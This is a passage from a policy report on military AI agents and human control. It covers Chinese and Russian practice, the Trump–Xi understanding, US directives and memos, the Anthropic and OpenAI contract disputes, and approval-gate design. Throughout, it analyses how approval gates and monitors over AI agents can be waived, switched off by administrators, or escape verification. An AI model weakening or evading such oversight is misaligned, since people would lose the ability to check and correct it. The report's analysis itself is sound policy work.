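An army's published rules may not match its practice. An army with none may still make its staff ask a general about everything, and one with strict rules may take only 20 seconds over each target, as some Israeli officers described. The enemy's agents may also act faster because it has better models or more computing power, in which case a force that drops its own approval step will still have the worse agents.

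The case for dropping a control depends on the claim that the enemy gains an advantage by operating without it. That claim is the hardest of the four to support, because an enemy will advertise its agents' successes and conceal their failures. A force can test part of it by running exercises in which only one side's agents need approval, and counting both mistaken and missed strikes.

### What China's military writes and buys

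US planners worry most about China. Its armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), describe their modernisation as a move towards "intelligentized" warfare, in which AI analyses large amounts of data so that commanders can decide faster and strike more precisely. *PLA Watch #18* (Morris, Gao and Cheng, 2026) describes several recent PLA articles that present AI as a way to observe, decide and act before the enemy can.

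The same articles consistently call for human control. Some PLA writers warn of a "Tacitus Trap", in which repeated errors or opaque reasoning would destroy officers' trust in AI-assisted decisions and undermine the authority of command. Others discuss who should supervise a system and how to keep its behaviour in line with human intent, often alongside calls for more autonomy. The articles therefore don't support the claim that China has fewer rules, but they don't refute it either, since a journal article isn't an order and outsiders can't tell which ideas reached the units.

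The Communist Party is unlikely to welcome AI agents that act independently, because it works hard to prevent military officers from doing so. The PLA is the Party's army, under Mao Zedong's principle that the Party commands the gun, and political commissars share authority with commanders in its units.

But distrust of officers can also make a military rely more on machines. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, report that the PLA sees AI decision aids as a way to make up for weaknesses in its officer corps. If Beijing trusts an agent at headquarters more than a captain in the field, it may strictly limit who can give the agent orders but leave few people able to question its recommendations. Those limits would be designed to keep the force loyal and wouldn't necessarily catch the agent's errors.

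Probasco and colleagues studied more than 9,000 AI-related procurement notices that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. In one, the PLA sought a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. In another, it sought software that would collect data on network activity and take defensive action when it discovered a vulnerability. Most of the targeting requests were for help finding, identifying and tracking targets, much the same work Maven does for the United States.

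Budgets were mostly small and deadlines were often only three to six months, which suggests the projects were experiments. The researchers say the notices don't show whether any proposal produced a working system that the PLA adopted. The notices are no longer online and the study doesn't cite them individually, so other researchers would have trouble checking the details.

*DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) found dozens of procurement documents over six months that requested tools based on language models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. These were a tiny share of the notices on the procurement platform, which posts about 25,000 a day. Reuters could not verify all of the tenders behind this research, according to NDTV's *Robot Dogs, AI Drone Swarms*. Taiwan News (2025) gives Reuters's figure as about a dozen tenders that year. The security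 company Recorded Future (2025) thought the PLA was probably already using DeepSeek's models for intelligence work.

In April 2026, CSET's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* went further, stating that the PLA was "actively adopting" commercial language models. Its evidence was again requests for proposals. Probasco and colleagues, also at CSET, had said in February that such requests could not establish adoption. The April paper argues for restricting China's access to American computing power, and that case is stronger if the PLA already uses the models.

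Analysts could learn little about controls even from a perfect list of purchases, because a military that requests a fast system may still want controls on it. The US Army's project page for offensive cyber agents listed "minimal human oversight" as a requirement. A Chinese analyst who had read only that page might conclude that American agents operate almost unsupervised, although the head of Army Cyber Command says all of its work with agents still has a human in the loop. American analysts reading PLA tenders could easily make the same mistake.

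The PLA wants AI to speed up its decisions and is testing many ways to do this. There is little evidence that it has fielded agents in combat roles, and almost no evidence that it controls its agents less tightly than the United States does. Probasco and colleagues think that China trails in the most advanced models, but warn that having better models doesn't guarantee that the American military will use them better. Morris and colleagues say that broad purges of weapons scientists could disrupt Chinese programmes. At least nine defence-linked members of China's top scientific academies have lost their titles in recent years.

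### Russia

Russia opposes a new treaty on autonomous weapons, but so do the United States and Israel, as the Russian magazine Profile notes in *США и Китай договорились не допускать автономного применения ИИ в военных операциях*. Russia's position in treaty talks is therefore poor evidence that it has fewer rules than the United States.

Ukraine learns about Russian equipment from recovered wreckage. In June 2025 its military intelligence service described a Russian attack drone, the V2U, that it said could search for and select targets using an onboard computer. The service has an interest in drawing attention to the foreign parts in Russian weapons, but a recovered drone is still much stronger evidence than a tender. The wreckage shows what the drone can do, though not how often its crews let it choose a target. The V2U is also much simpler than an agent that plans its own work.

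Authoritarian governments do not always remove people from their most dangerous systems. In the 1980s the Soviet Union considered a fully automatic system for nuclear retaliation. David Hoffman recounts in *The Dead Hand* (2009) that it instead built Perimeter, in which officers in a bunker had to make the final decision to launch.

### What Chinese commentators think of the Americans

American writers cite Chinese plans as a reason to adopt AI faster. Annett and Giordano, for example, argue that rivals' ideas about intelligentized warfare put pressure on US forces to do so. Chinese officials say the United States is the country losing control.

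On 11 March 2026, responding to reports that the US military had used AI extensively against Venezuela and Iran, Chinese defence ministry spokesman Jiang Bin warned that letting algorithms decide who lives or dies risked "technological runaway". He said the world of *The Terminator* might one day become real (TRT World's *China warns US military use of AI could breach ethical limits*). Robert Work had used the same film to describe America's competitors. On 24 September, the day Trump hosted Xi at a state dinner, Jiang repeated that weapons must always stay under human control (Sina Finance's *国防部：人工智能军事应用应当坚持以人主导* (2026)).

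Chinese state television has also used an American mistake as evidence of how dangerous military AI has become. CCTV News' *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026) retold a CNN story about a US naval patrol that prepared to board a merchant ship because an intelligence report wrongly said it was carrying nuclear material. Just before the operation, an officer looked into the intelligence report and found that an analyst had written it with the help of a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. The incident equally shows an American officer catching an AI error in time.

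Other Chinese-language commentary varies in quality. An opinion article in the Hong Kong outlet HK01, *美國軍事深陷AI迷局*, portrays the US military as unable to control its own AI. It says Maven recognises tanks about 60 per cent of the time in good weather and 30 per cent in bad, but not who measured this or when. It also blames the Minab school strike on AI that used outdated coordinates. Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026) is more careful. It finds too little public evidence to blame Maven or any particular model for Minab, and focuses on whether reviewers have enough time, information and authority to reject a recommendation.

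Morris and colleagues call Beijing's criticism hypocritical, since the PLA is pursuing the same capabilities. That is fair, but Chinese officials can want a capability and still worry about how the United States uses it. A Chinese planner who believes the criticism has as much reason to drop controls as an American who believes the worst about the PLA. Both sides could then remove useful controls because of mistaken beliefs about each other, and both would end up worse off.

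### Why outsiders can't see a control

An administrator can switch off a software control in seconds, and satellite images would not show the change. The Fudan analysis points out that AI enters military work through plug-ins, interfaces and parts of larger systems, often without anyone buying it as a weapon. A complete inventory of a country's weapons could therefore omit the agents that matter most.

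Inspections would reveal less about AI agents than they do about missiles. An inspector could confirm that one copy of an agent needed an officer's approval that morning, but the operators could change the setting by evening or run another copy elsewhere. Cryptographic checks built into a chip could, in principle, prove which software a computer is running, but not that every other computer is running the same software or that the officer reads the requests. A potential enemy would also learn how to defeat the agent from a thorough inspection, so a military has a good reason to refuse one.

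Analysts can observe how fast the enemy acts, but they can't infer the reason from speed alone. By the queueing formula used earlier, a review team that can clear 60 requests an hour and receives 20 would answer about 86 per cent of them within three minutes. From outside, that would look much like having no gate. If the enemy is fast because it has more reviewers, a force could match it by adding reviewers.

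For a commander deciding whether to keep a gate, the enemy's speed matters more than the reason for it. In an earlier example, removing a gate made sense only if it added more than 4.5 percentage points to the chance of victory. Suppose it would add 3 points against a slow enemy and 5 against a fast one, and let p be the probability that the enemy is fast. The expected gain is then

3 + 2p

which passes 4.5 only if p is above 0.75. The numbers are invented, but they show that a suspicion isn't enough. A commander who thinks there is an even chance that the enemy is fast should keep the gate, whereas one who plans for the worst case sets p at 1 and removes it.

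### The bomber gap, the missile gap and the opposite mistake

Planners often assume the worst when they can't see what an enemy has. Analysts may be blamed for a defeat if they miss a threat, but exaggerating one mostly wastes money, and secrecy makes the exaggeration hard to disprove. Armed services may also favour alarming estimates that support their budgets.

In July 1955 the Soviet Union displayed its new long-range bomber, which NATO called the Bison, at an air show near Moscow. By the usual account, the same few aircraft circled out of sight and flew past again, so foreign observers counted far more bombers than existed. American analysts estimated how many Soviet factories could build and forecast a fleet of several hundred heavy bombers by the end of the decade. Senators warned of a "bomber gap", and in 1956 Congress gave the US Air Force roughly $900 million more than President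 Eisenhower had requested. That summer U-2 spy planes began photographing Soviet airfields and found far fewer bombers than the forecasts implied. The Soviet Union eventually built only about a hundred Bisons.

The missile gap followed a similar course. The US Air Force produced the high estimates described earlier, but the Army and Navy, which didn't stand to gain a large missile force from a higher figure, believed that the Soviet Union had very few intercontinental missiles. Satellite photographs settled the question in 1961. In both cases analysts had treated what the Soviet Union might be able to build as a forecast of what it would build. People make a similar leap when they treat a PLA tender as evidence of an agent in service.

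Photographs corrected both mistakes within a few years. But the approval gates in an enemy's software can't be photographed, so a false belief about that software might last for an entire war.

Underestimating an adversary can be just as serious a mistake. Before the Second World War, Japan secretly developed the Type 93 torpedo, which ran on pure oxygen and could travel several times as far as American torpedoes at similar speeds. US commanders didn't know its range and repeatedly fought within it. At the Battle of Tassafaronga in November 1942, eight Japanese destroyers sank one American cruiser and badly damaged three others, losing only one of their own.

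An advantage in agents could stay hidden in the same way. China could hold exercises with every approval gate switched on and prepare different settings for war, and its tenders and public statements would look as they do now. The lack of evidence that the PLA uses fewer controls is therefore only weak evidence that it keeps them. Planners should give less weight to claims about the enemy's doctrine than to signs that the enemy's speed is changing results, such as a rising share of targets that escape because approval came too late.

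### The understanding of 19 November 2026

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should be involved in military uses of AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him using "SI" for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI.

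Bessent described the agreement in two ways. He first said that humans should always be involved "in any military decisions that SI makes", and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". Later he said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The later version requires much less, because it would be met even if a president ordered a campaign and agents then chose every target in it. The Czech site Centrum.cz asked whether approving a whole operation would be enough or a commander would have to confirm each strike.

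No written statement after the talks included the understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese account is broader and vaguer. In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi calls on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The newspaper doesn't connect this to military decisions. NDTV Profit's *'Always Under Human Control'* shows that Xi had used almost the same words about AI in general at the White House in September, so they aren't evidence of a new Chinese commitment in November.

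On the day of the meeting, Trump told NBC that he and Xi both thought at least minimal limits on AI would be good. Asked what the minimum was, he said they hadn't discussed definitions (張, 2026, *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI*). He was talking about AI generally, so the leaders could have discussed military uses in more detail, but nobody has published any evidence that they did.

Xi's November 2024 statement with President Joe Biden was narrower and clearer. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reports that, according to the White House, the two leaders agreed that people must keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons, and that an official Chinese summary echoed this. Both governments also promised to develop military AI prudently. CCTV repeated both points in October 2026, which suggests Beijing still stands by them.

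The nuclear statement concerns one decision, which the top leadership makes in both countries. Keeping a person in charge of it causes little delay, and a mistake could destroy the country that made it, so each government has a strong reason to comply whatever the other does. "Major military actions" could cover thousands of decisions, some of them urgent. The governments would have to agree on whether a cyberattack counts as major, whether missile defence is exempt, and how much a person must know and do to be "involved". An officer who approves a strike without seeing the raw intelligence might count as involved but add little protection.

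Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, as TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be* points out. The 2024 statement had no verification either. Project Ploughshares' *Agentic warfare and the role of the human*, written in 2025, recommended verification and incident reporting because the two countries trusted each other so little.

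Incident reporting is the more realistic of the two. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, and Kevin Rudd, the former Australian prime minister, told CCTV he understood that it was already operating. If an agent breaks into the other side's network without orders, its government could use the channel to explain that it didn't intend an attack. Neither government could use the channel to confirm that the other's controls are switched on. But if both sides used it honestly, each would learn how often the other's agents fail, which would make it harder to believe that an uncontrolled agent has only advantages.

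History gives little reason to rely on a promise that nobody can check. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned biological weapons but provided for no routine inspections. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas show in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012) that the Soviet Union signed it and then greatly expanded a secret programme. Many people in the programme believed that the Americans were cheating too, but President Richard Nixon had ended the American offensive programme in 1969, partly because his advisers thought the weapons had little military value.

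A promise between the United States and China would probably work in a similar way. If removing a control would bring a large military gain, an unverifiable promise is unlikely to stop either side. No promise is needed if the control protects the force that uses it. A promise could matter most between these cases, where each side would keep its controls if it expected the other to do the same. This is the middle range in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where secrecy also makes restraint harder to sustain.

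The November understanding could affect those expectations only slightly, because the two governments haven't published the same commitment. It may be more useful inside the US military, where an officer who objects to removing an approval gate can now cite the president's reported agreement to human involvement, although a television interview by the Treasury secretary isn't an order. Kitsch Liao, a China specialist at the Atlantic Council, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions people must make, commanders under wartime pressure could start relying on the machine's recommendations. He also said that the PLA wants AI in order to act faster than its adversaries. Nothing either government has published since the summit would require the PLA to slow down.

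## Finding out who can lift a control and under what rules

An officer who wants to keep or remove an approval gate has to know whose permission that takes. In the headquarters described earlier, someone must approve each new task that an agent proposes for a surveillance drone. If the headquarters' own commander made that rule, the commander can drop it the same evening, but if Congress made it, perhaps nobody in the theatre of war can. The gate looks the same on the screen either way, and most of the people who use it probably don't know who made the rule.

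### From statute to software setting

The United States is the easiest country in which to trace who can lift a control, because it publishes many of its rules. The table gives the usual position, but there are exceptions.

| Where the requirement comes from | Who can normally lift it | What shows that it has gone |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress, or an official whom the statute allows to waive it | A new law or a written decision |
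| Presidential memorandum | The president | A new memorandum, sometimes with a classified annex |
| Department directive or instruction | The secretary, the deputy secretary or another official it names | A new edition, or a signed waiver that may stay secret |
| Command order | The commander who gave it, or a superior | Another order, usually classified |
| Technical setting | Whoever has administrator rights | An entry in a log, if the system keeps one |
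| Vendor contract | Both parties together, though the government can also end the contract | An amendment, which is seldom public |

Statutes are the hardest rules to remove, but officials can waive some of them. A 2002 law, since amended, lets the secretary of defense waive testing and purchasing statutes to get troops equipment they urgently need to prevent combat deaths. Someone who finds that a test is "required by law" therefore still needs to check for a waiver clause.

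A presidential memorandum can disappear with its author. In October 2024 President Biden issued one on AI in national security, and the framework that went with it barred agencies from using AI to take people out of the president's decisions on nuclear weapons. President Trump rescinded the memorandum and its associated guidance in June 2026, less than 20 months later. (Other US commitments on nuclear decisions, such as the 2024 statement with Xi, don't depend on it.)

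Some documents that look like rules are not binding. In 2021 the Pentagon set out six tenets of responsible AI, which include real-time monitoring. Alissa Czyz directed a review of Pentagon AI projects for the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency. She pointed out that the tenets are based on a memo and are "not a department instruction", according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Four of the ten officials in her survey said their projects' requirements weren't aligned with the tenets, and none of the four would have needed a waiver for this.

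People lower down can also defeat a rule without changing its text. The Minuteman launch panel met a requirement from the secretary of defense, but the Strategic Air Command, by Blair's account, set the code to zeros. Anyone tracing who can lift a control therefore has to check both the written rule and the actual setting, and find out who has the administrator's password, which for an AI agent may be a contractor's engineer.

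In the headquarters example, the gate on the drone tasks is most likely a command order entered as a software setting. The commander can lift the order and an administrator can change the setting, and neither has to tell anyone in Washington.

### The January 2026 memo

Department of War (2026) set out the Pentagon's AI strategy in a six-page memo that Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, signed on 9 January. It is the clearest public guide to how his department wants officials to weigh controls against speed.

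Hegseth wrote that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He didn't define alignment, which could refer to an AI system's aims or, as it often does in large bureaucracies, to agreement between offices. Neither meaning covers controls, and someone who accepts imperfect alignment arguably has more reason to want them. But an official who asks for another month to get a monitor working will have trouble arguing this when the secretary has said that moving too slowly is the greater risk.

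The memo also tells officials to approach risk tradeoffs "as if we were at war". By the test described earlier, dropping a control makes sense only if it adds enough to the chance of victory, and in peacetime a delayed approval rarely loses anyone a battle. Officials who reason as if they were at war will count a benefit from speed that the force isn't yet getting. Hegseth's best reply would be that a force can't use in a war what it didn't field beforehand. That is a good argument for buying and practising with agents early, but a weaker one for removing their controls early, because a force can switch off an approval gate much faster than it can build an agent.

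Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, has to run a monthly "Barrier Removal Board", which may waive any requirement that isn't in a statute and escalate whatever it can't resolve. Hegseth's list of what he regards as blockers includes testing and certification, limits on data sharing, and authorisations to operate, which are the security approvals a system needs before it can join a network. Several of these are controls as this report uses the term, or ways for officials to impose them. For example, an authorisation to operate may allow an agent onto a network only if the agent can't reach certain databases.

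A request to a board that meets once a month would wait about two weeks on average, which is too long for a commander in the middle of an offensive, so the board would mostly grant waivers before a war. The weakening of the human check on Patriot also came before a war, as did the cuts in civilian-protection staff that officials blamed after the Minab strike. The memo doesn't require waivers to expire or the board to publish a list of them, so a commander may not know which tests an agent skipped by the time fighting starts.

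Other parts of the memo put pressure on controls without waiving any:

- An official who refuses a data request from the chief digital and AI officer has seven days to justify the refusal to Michael, who can overrule it or take it to the deputy secretary. Nobody has to justify granting one.
- Vendors' newest models must be available to the armed forces within 30 days of public release.
- The department will decide future funding mainly by how much people use an AI system and how much it helps their missions, and monthly reports will track how quickly the leading projects deploy.

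The 30-day target could leave test results for monitors out of date most of the time. Suppose a vendor releases a new model every 60 days, and testers need 45 days to measure how many of each model's mistakes the monitor catches. The force would then have a current figure for only 15 days in every 60. The funding rule matters because people will use an agent less if a control makes it slower or more annoying, and the agent's managers will see that in their budget.

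The memo also calls for models free of usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. It gave officials 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services. That language limits what a vendor can forbid, but soldiers must still follow orders and department policy, which may prohibit things the law permits.

The memo repeals no statute, and the laws of war still apply. It doesn't mention Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomous weapons, and it doesn't tell commanders to remove approval gates, connect isolated agents or stop keeping logs. Commanders can still order strict controls. But the memo changes who has to explain themselves, and a later memo makes that more explicit.

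On 28 September Hegseth signed guidance on weapons that shoot down drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system, that anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation, and that approvers who see low or manageable risk will give temporary permission while the paperwork is completed. If an approver hasn't answered within 30 days, the requester must tell the secretary's office. The guidance covers how fast units get such weapons and doesn't change the rules for firing them. It isn't about AI agents, but the same method would be easy to apply to them, and it could reverse the personal incentives that favour controls. An official who has to sign every refusal, and whose approvals attract no notice, may refuse too rarely. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues 'corrected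 copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that Hegseth put out a corrected copy in November, so a directive may be superseded within two months.

### Directive 3000.09

People who say that the US military keeps humans in charge of force most often cite the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09 and first issued in 2012. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

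The directive allows autonomous weapons, which it defines as weapon systems that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, but it puts some of them through two extra reviews. It doesn't require a person to approve each strike. War on the Rocks' *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), by a former official whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive, describes the belief that it requires such approval as perhaps the most pernicious myth about it.

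Three officials must approve the weapon before formal development begins: the under secretary for policy, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and the under secretary for research and engineering, a post Michael now holds. The same group must approve it again before it goes into service, with the under secretary for acquisition in place of Michael. According to the former official, they work through a simple checklist of existing rules to confirm that the weapon works as it should and complies with US law.

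In a case of "urgent military need" the deputy secretary can waive most of this review, but not the legal part of it. Human Rights Watch (2023) considers the waiver a significant loophole. There is little evidence on how officials use it, because the review itself went unused for years. Breaking Defense (2023) quotes a Pentagon spokesperson who said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the review. That could mean either that no proposal had met the conditions for review or that the deputy secretary had waived it for those that did.

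Whether the directive covers an agent that recommends targets depends on how the agent connects to a weapon. The directive excludes systems that aren't weapon systems, and an agent at a headquarters that ranks buildings for a commander is probably just software. A lawyer could argue that the agent is part of a weapon system, since the Pentagon's usual definition includes the equipment that supports the weapon. Even if that argument succeeded, the system would count as semi-autonomous as long as a person selected the targets, even if software found, identified and prioritized them. It would then have to meet the directive's general requirements on design and testing, but it wouldn't need the senior review.

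Agent Network therefore appears to fall outside the senior review, because the department says commanders make every decision. Davidovic's objection applies here, since an officer who approves an agent's proposal in 20 seconds counts under the directive as having selected the target, even if they gave it little thought.

The directive also excludes autonomous cyberspace capabilities and unarmed platforms, so it does not cover offensive cyber agents of the kind the Army is seeking or the surveillance drones in the headquarters example.

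The directive does provide some protection for armed drones, even in the middle of a battle. Suppose an agent proposes strikes and a drone fires only when an officer approves. If the commander removes the approval step, the agent and the drone together can select and engage targets without further intervention, which makes them an autonomous weapon system by the directive's definition. The commander would then need the senior review or a waiver from the deputy secretary. An exception for defending crewed bases and ships against sudden or massed attacks wouldn't cover an offensive. This protection works only if someone on the staff recognises that changing a software setting has created a new kind of weapon. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, says that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, so a busy staff may fail to recognise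 this.

The official assurance is much broader than the rule. In June a Pentagon official said that the department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV, reported the same day that the military had revised its targeting doctrine in April without announcing it. In current practice, the new text says, a human initiates actions. It envisages moving to systems in which AI initiates them and people monitor, and says that faster warfare and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas. Doctrine guides commanders and doesn't repeal a directive, and the passage comes from a chapter about the future. Still, the promise to always keep a human in the loop seems to rest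 mainly on command practice, which commanders can change.

The directive is overdue for revision. On 5 June 2026 Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update it and required a review every year after that. No new edition had become public by early December, so the 2023 text appears to remain in force. A 2023 law requires the department to tell the congressional defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive, so a few legislators should know of a change before the public does.

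The president's instructions for the update could support either loosening or keeping controls. The memorandum calls for eliminating "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but it also requires AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. That is close to the definition of control used here, and an official who wants to keep a monitor could cite it. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the American privacy group EPIC accuses the memorandum of paying lip service to constitutional rights. Critics can't yet judge the rules on weapons, because the memorandum leaves those to the update.

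Britain's rules differ from America's mostly in what they cover. A 2022 Ministry of Defence policy opposes AI-enabled weapons that operate without meaningful, context-appropriate human involvement, which goes further than the American wording. Since November 2024, an internal rulebook called JSP 936 has governed AI across the ministry, including systems that aren't weapons, and has required defence organisations to name a senior officer responsible for AI. An agent that recommends targets would therefore come under the British rules whether or not its makers classified it as a weapon. But the ministry wrote both documents and can change them without a vote in Parliament, so the controls in them are about as easy to remove as those in an American department directive.

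### Anthropic, OpenAI and the power to say no

Contracts with AI companies can also limit how the military uses their products. In early 2026 the Pentagon fought one company over its limits and signed with another. This report doesn't count a vendor's usage terms as controls on an agent, but both cases are evidence of which restrictions the Pentagon will tolerate.

Anthropic's model Claude was already running on classified networks. The company allowed most military uses but refused mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted terms that permitted any lawful use. On 27 February, after talks failed, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the military six months to phase them out. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally applies to firms tied to foreign adversaries.

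Michael's stated objection, which iTnews reported in March, was that a model might stop in the middle of an operation. A commander has good reason to worry about that, because a refusal at a critical moment deprives the force of a capability, and the person who wrote the rule behind the refusal answers to a company rather than to the military.

That same night, OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work. According to Axios, the Pentagon accepted OpenAI's terms on cloud-only deployment and monitoring. OpenAI said it would keep its own safety filters and that its cleared staff would stay involved. Running only in the cloud limits the model's affordances, and the company argued that this rules out fully autonomous weapons, because the model would have to run on the weapon itself. That is plausible for a drone that has to work under jamming, but the cloud-only term doesn't restrict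 an agent at a headquarters, which can propose targets from the cloud.

One reading of these events is that the Pentagon objected to a vendor's veto, not to control as such. Later documents support this reading. Trump's June memorandum directs agencies to ensure, by contract or other means, that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify a military AI system without the government's approval. It also calls for systems that the government can monitor and correct. The Information reported in April that Google's classified agreement gives the company no right to veto lawful operational decisions and requires it to adjust its safety filters at the government's request.

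The department also imposes its own controls. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction that took effect on 8 September. A person must review and approve any AI-generated change to software functions critical to safety or security. Designated officials must be able to audit and monitor the use of AI services, and software teams must record which models they used. These rules slow programmers down, and Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, issued them eight months after Hegseth declared that speed wins.

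OpenAI's February terms suggest that the Pentagon did not object to every outside power to stop a model, because a company that maintains a model's filters can cause it to refuse a request. Perhaps officials trusted OpenAI more, or thought its filters were unlikely to interfere with their plans. It's also unclear how the terms fit with the June memorandum, which seems to require the government's approval before a vendor tightens a filter in a way that matters.

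The contract language OpenAI published offers a better explanation. It bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Anthropic had wanted a limit that would hold whatever the department's policy was, but OpenAI's limit follows that policy, which the department writes. OpenAI has said that the contract ties the department to its policies as they stood at signing. The published text does cite the January 2023 edition of Directive 3000.09 on testing, but the sentence about human control contains no date. Even the 2023 directive doesn't require a human to approve each strike, so it leaves considerable room for autonomous use.

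Anthropic sued in March. On 26 March a federal judge in San Francisco blocked the president's order and Hegseth's designation, finding that the company was likely to show that the government had retaliated against it for speaking publicly. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation under a different law. Both rulings were preliminary, and neither settled whether a vendor may keep such limits in a military contract. If the government was partly punishing a critic, we can infer less from its conduct about how it regards controls.

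The exemptions are more revealing than the lawsuits. The Wall Street Journal reported that US forces used Claude in the strikes on Iran, which began the day after Trump's order. On 6 March Davies told the department that it could keep Anthropic's products beyond the six months for mission-critical work with no viable alternative. So within about a week of declaring a supplier dangerous, the government had arranged to keep using its products where losing them would harm its work. Few officials may have believed in the danger, but this is a recent American case in which the officials who imposed a restriction made an exception to it in wartime because the restricted tool was useful.

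Trump's June memorandum turned such exceptions into a formal procedure. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, but the head of an agency can grant an exception for operational reasons. The exception lasts at most a year, and the agency head must personally report it to the White House in writing within 30 days. The administration limits these exceptions to its vendor policy more tightly than it limits waivers of safety tests. Under the January memo, the Barrier Removal Board can waive a safety test indefinitely.

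Together, the disputes suggest that the Pentagon will accept a costly control if it can lift the control on its own. A designer who wants a limit to last through a war gains little by writing it into a contract against the department's wishes, because the department can switch suppliers. The department resists a limit less if it has adopted the limit as its own policy, but the same officials can then remove it without outside approval.

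### A new command and an unfinished defence bill

The list of people who can lift a control may soon change. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, a headquarters under a four-star officer that would bring together the military's scattered drone programmes. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a schedule, dated 30 November, for sending Trump a candidate for commander by 7 January and having the command working at a basic level by 1 October 2027. Hegseth wants it to have "service-like authorities", which would let it buy equipment and shape careers as the Army and Navy do.

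National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* explains which of these steps need Congress. The president can create the command under existing law and notify Congress within 60 days, but the Senate must confirm its commander. Special budget and buying powers may need new legislation. According to the November schedule, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress doesn't pass that legislation.

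A single command could make controls easier to trace, because officers would know whom to ask about an armed drone. It could also remove a useful source of resistance. The Air Force could restrict Patriot in 2003 because its authority didn't depend on the Army. A Senate proposal would let a similar command conduct its own operational tests, so the officer responsible for getting drones into service quickly would also oversee the people who decide whether they are ready. US Special Operations Command already combines several of these roles. Much would depend on whether the testers could report problems to someone outside the command.

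The new command would probably have less influence over agents that work only at a headquarters or inside a network. Its approved mission is to build and sustain unmanned systems, and the public plans don't specify whether it would direct them in combat or leave that to the regional commanders. The Barrier Removal Board and Army Cyber Command would keep their authority over the agents they deal with now.

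The Senate proposal is part of the defence authorisation bill for fiscal 2027, the annual law that sets military policy. Only the Senate's version would authorise the command. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reports that the House passed its version by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July. The Senate had failed to open debate on its version earlier that month and hadn't returned to it by mid-November, so committee staff were negotiating a compromise that both chambers could pass before the end of the year. In early December, Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reported doubts about support for the command after signals from the chairman of the House Armed Services Committee.

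Until the bill becomes law, its limits and reporting duties bind no one. Both versions expire on 3 January 2027, when a new Congress with Democratic majorities in both chambers takes over. Adam Smith, who is in line to chair the House committee, has said his party's first priority there will be overseeing the department, with more public testimony from senior officials. He could ask how many waivers the Barrier Removal Board has granted and whether the deputy secretary has ever waived a review under Directive 3000.09. Passing a law that required an answer would be harder, because Trump could veto it and neither party won enough seats to override him alone.

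## Designing controls that commanders will keep, and checking that they still work

In most headquarters, the officer who can remove a control is the one it slows down, or someone who works nearby. That officer may remove it during an offensive despite rules made in Washington, so designers have to give commanders their own reasons to keep it. The best reasons are that the control causes little delay and protects the force using it.

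### Limits on what the agent can do

One option is to make an agent wait for approval only before actions that nobody can undo. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a civilian system that already works this way. It supervises agents that use web pages, and its developers sort every type of action in advance. The agent can scroll down a page without asking, because that is never irreversible, but it must ask before uploading a file, which always is. For actions that are only sometimes irreversible, such as clicking a button, a second AI model decides whether a person needs to look. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds a middle category, in which the agent goes ahead but notifies someone who can reverse the action. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends first checking every action against a list of forbidden ones, then sorting the rest by how much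 damage they could do and whether anyone can undo them.

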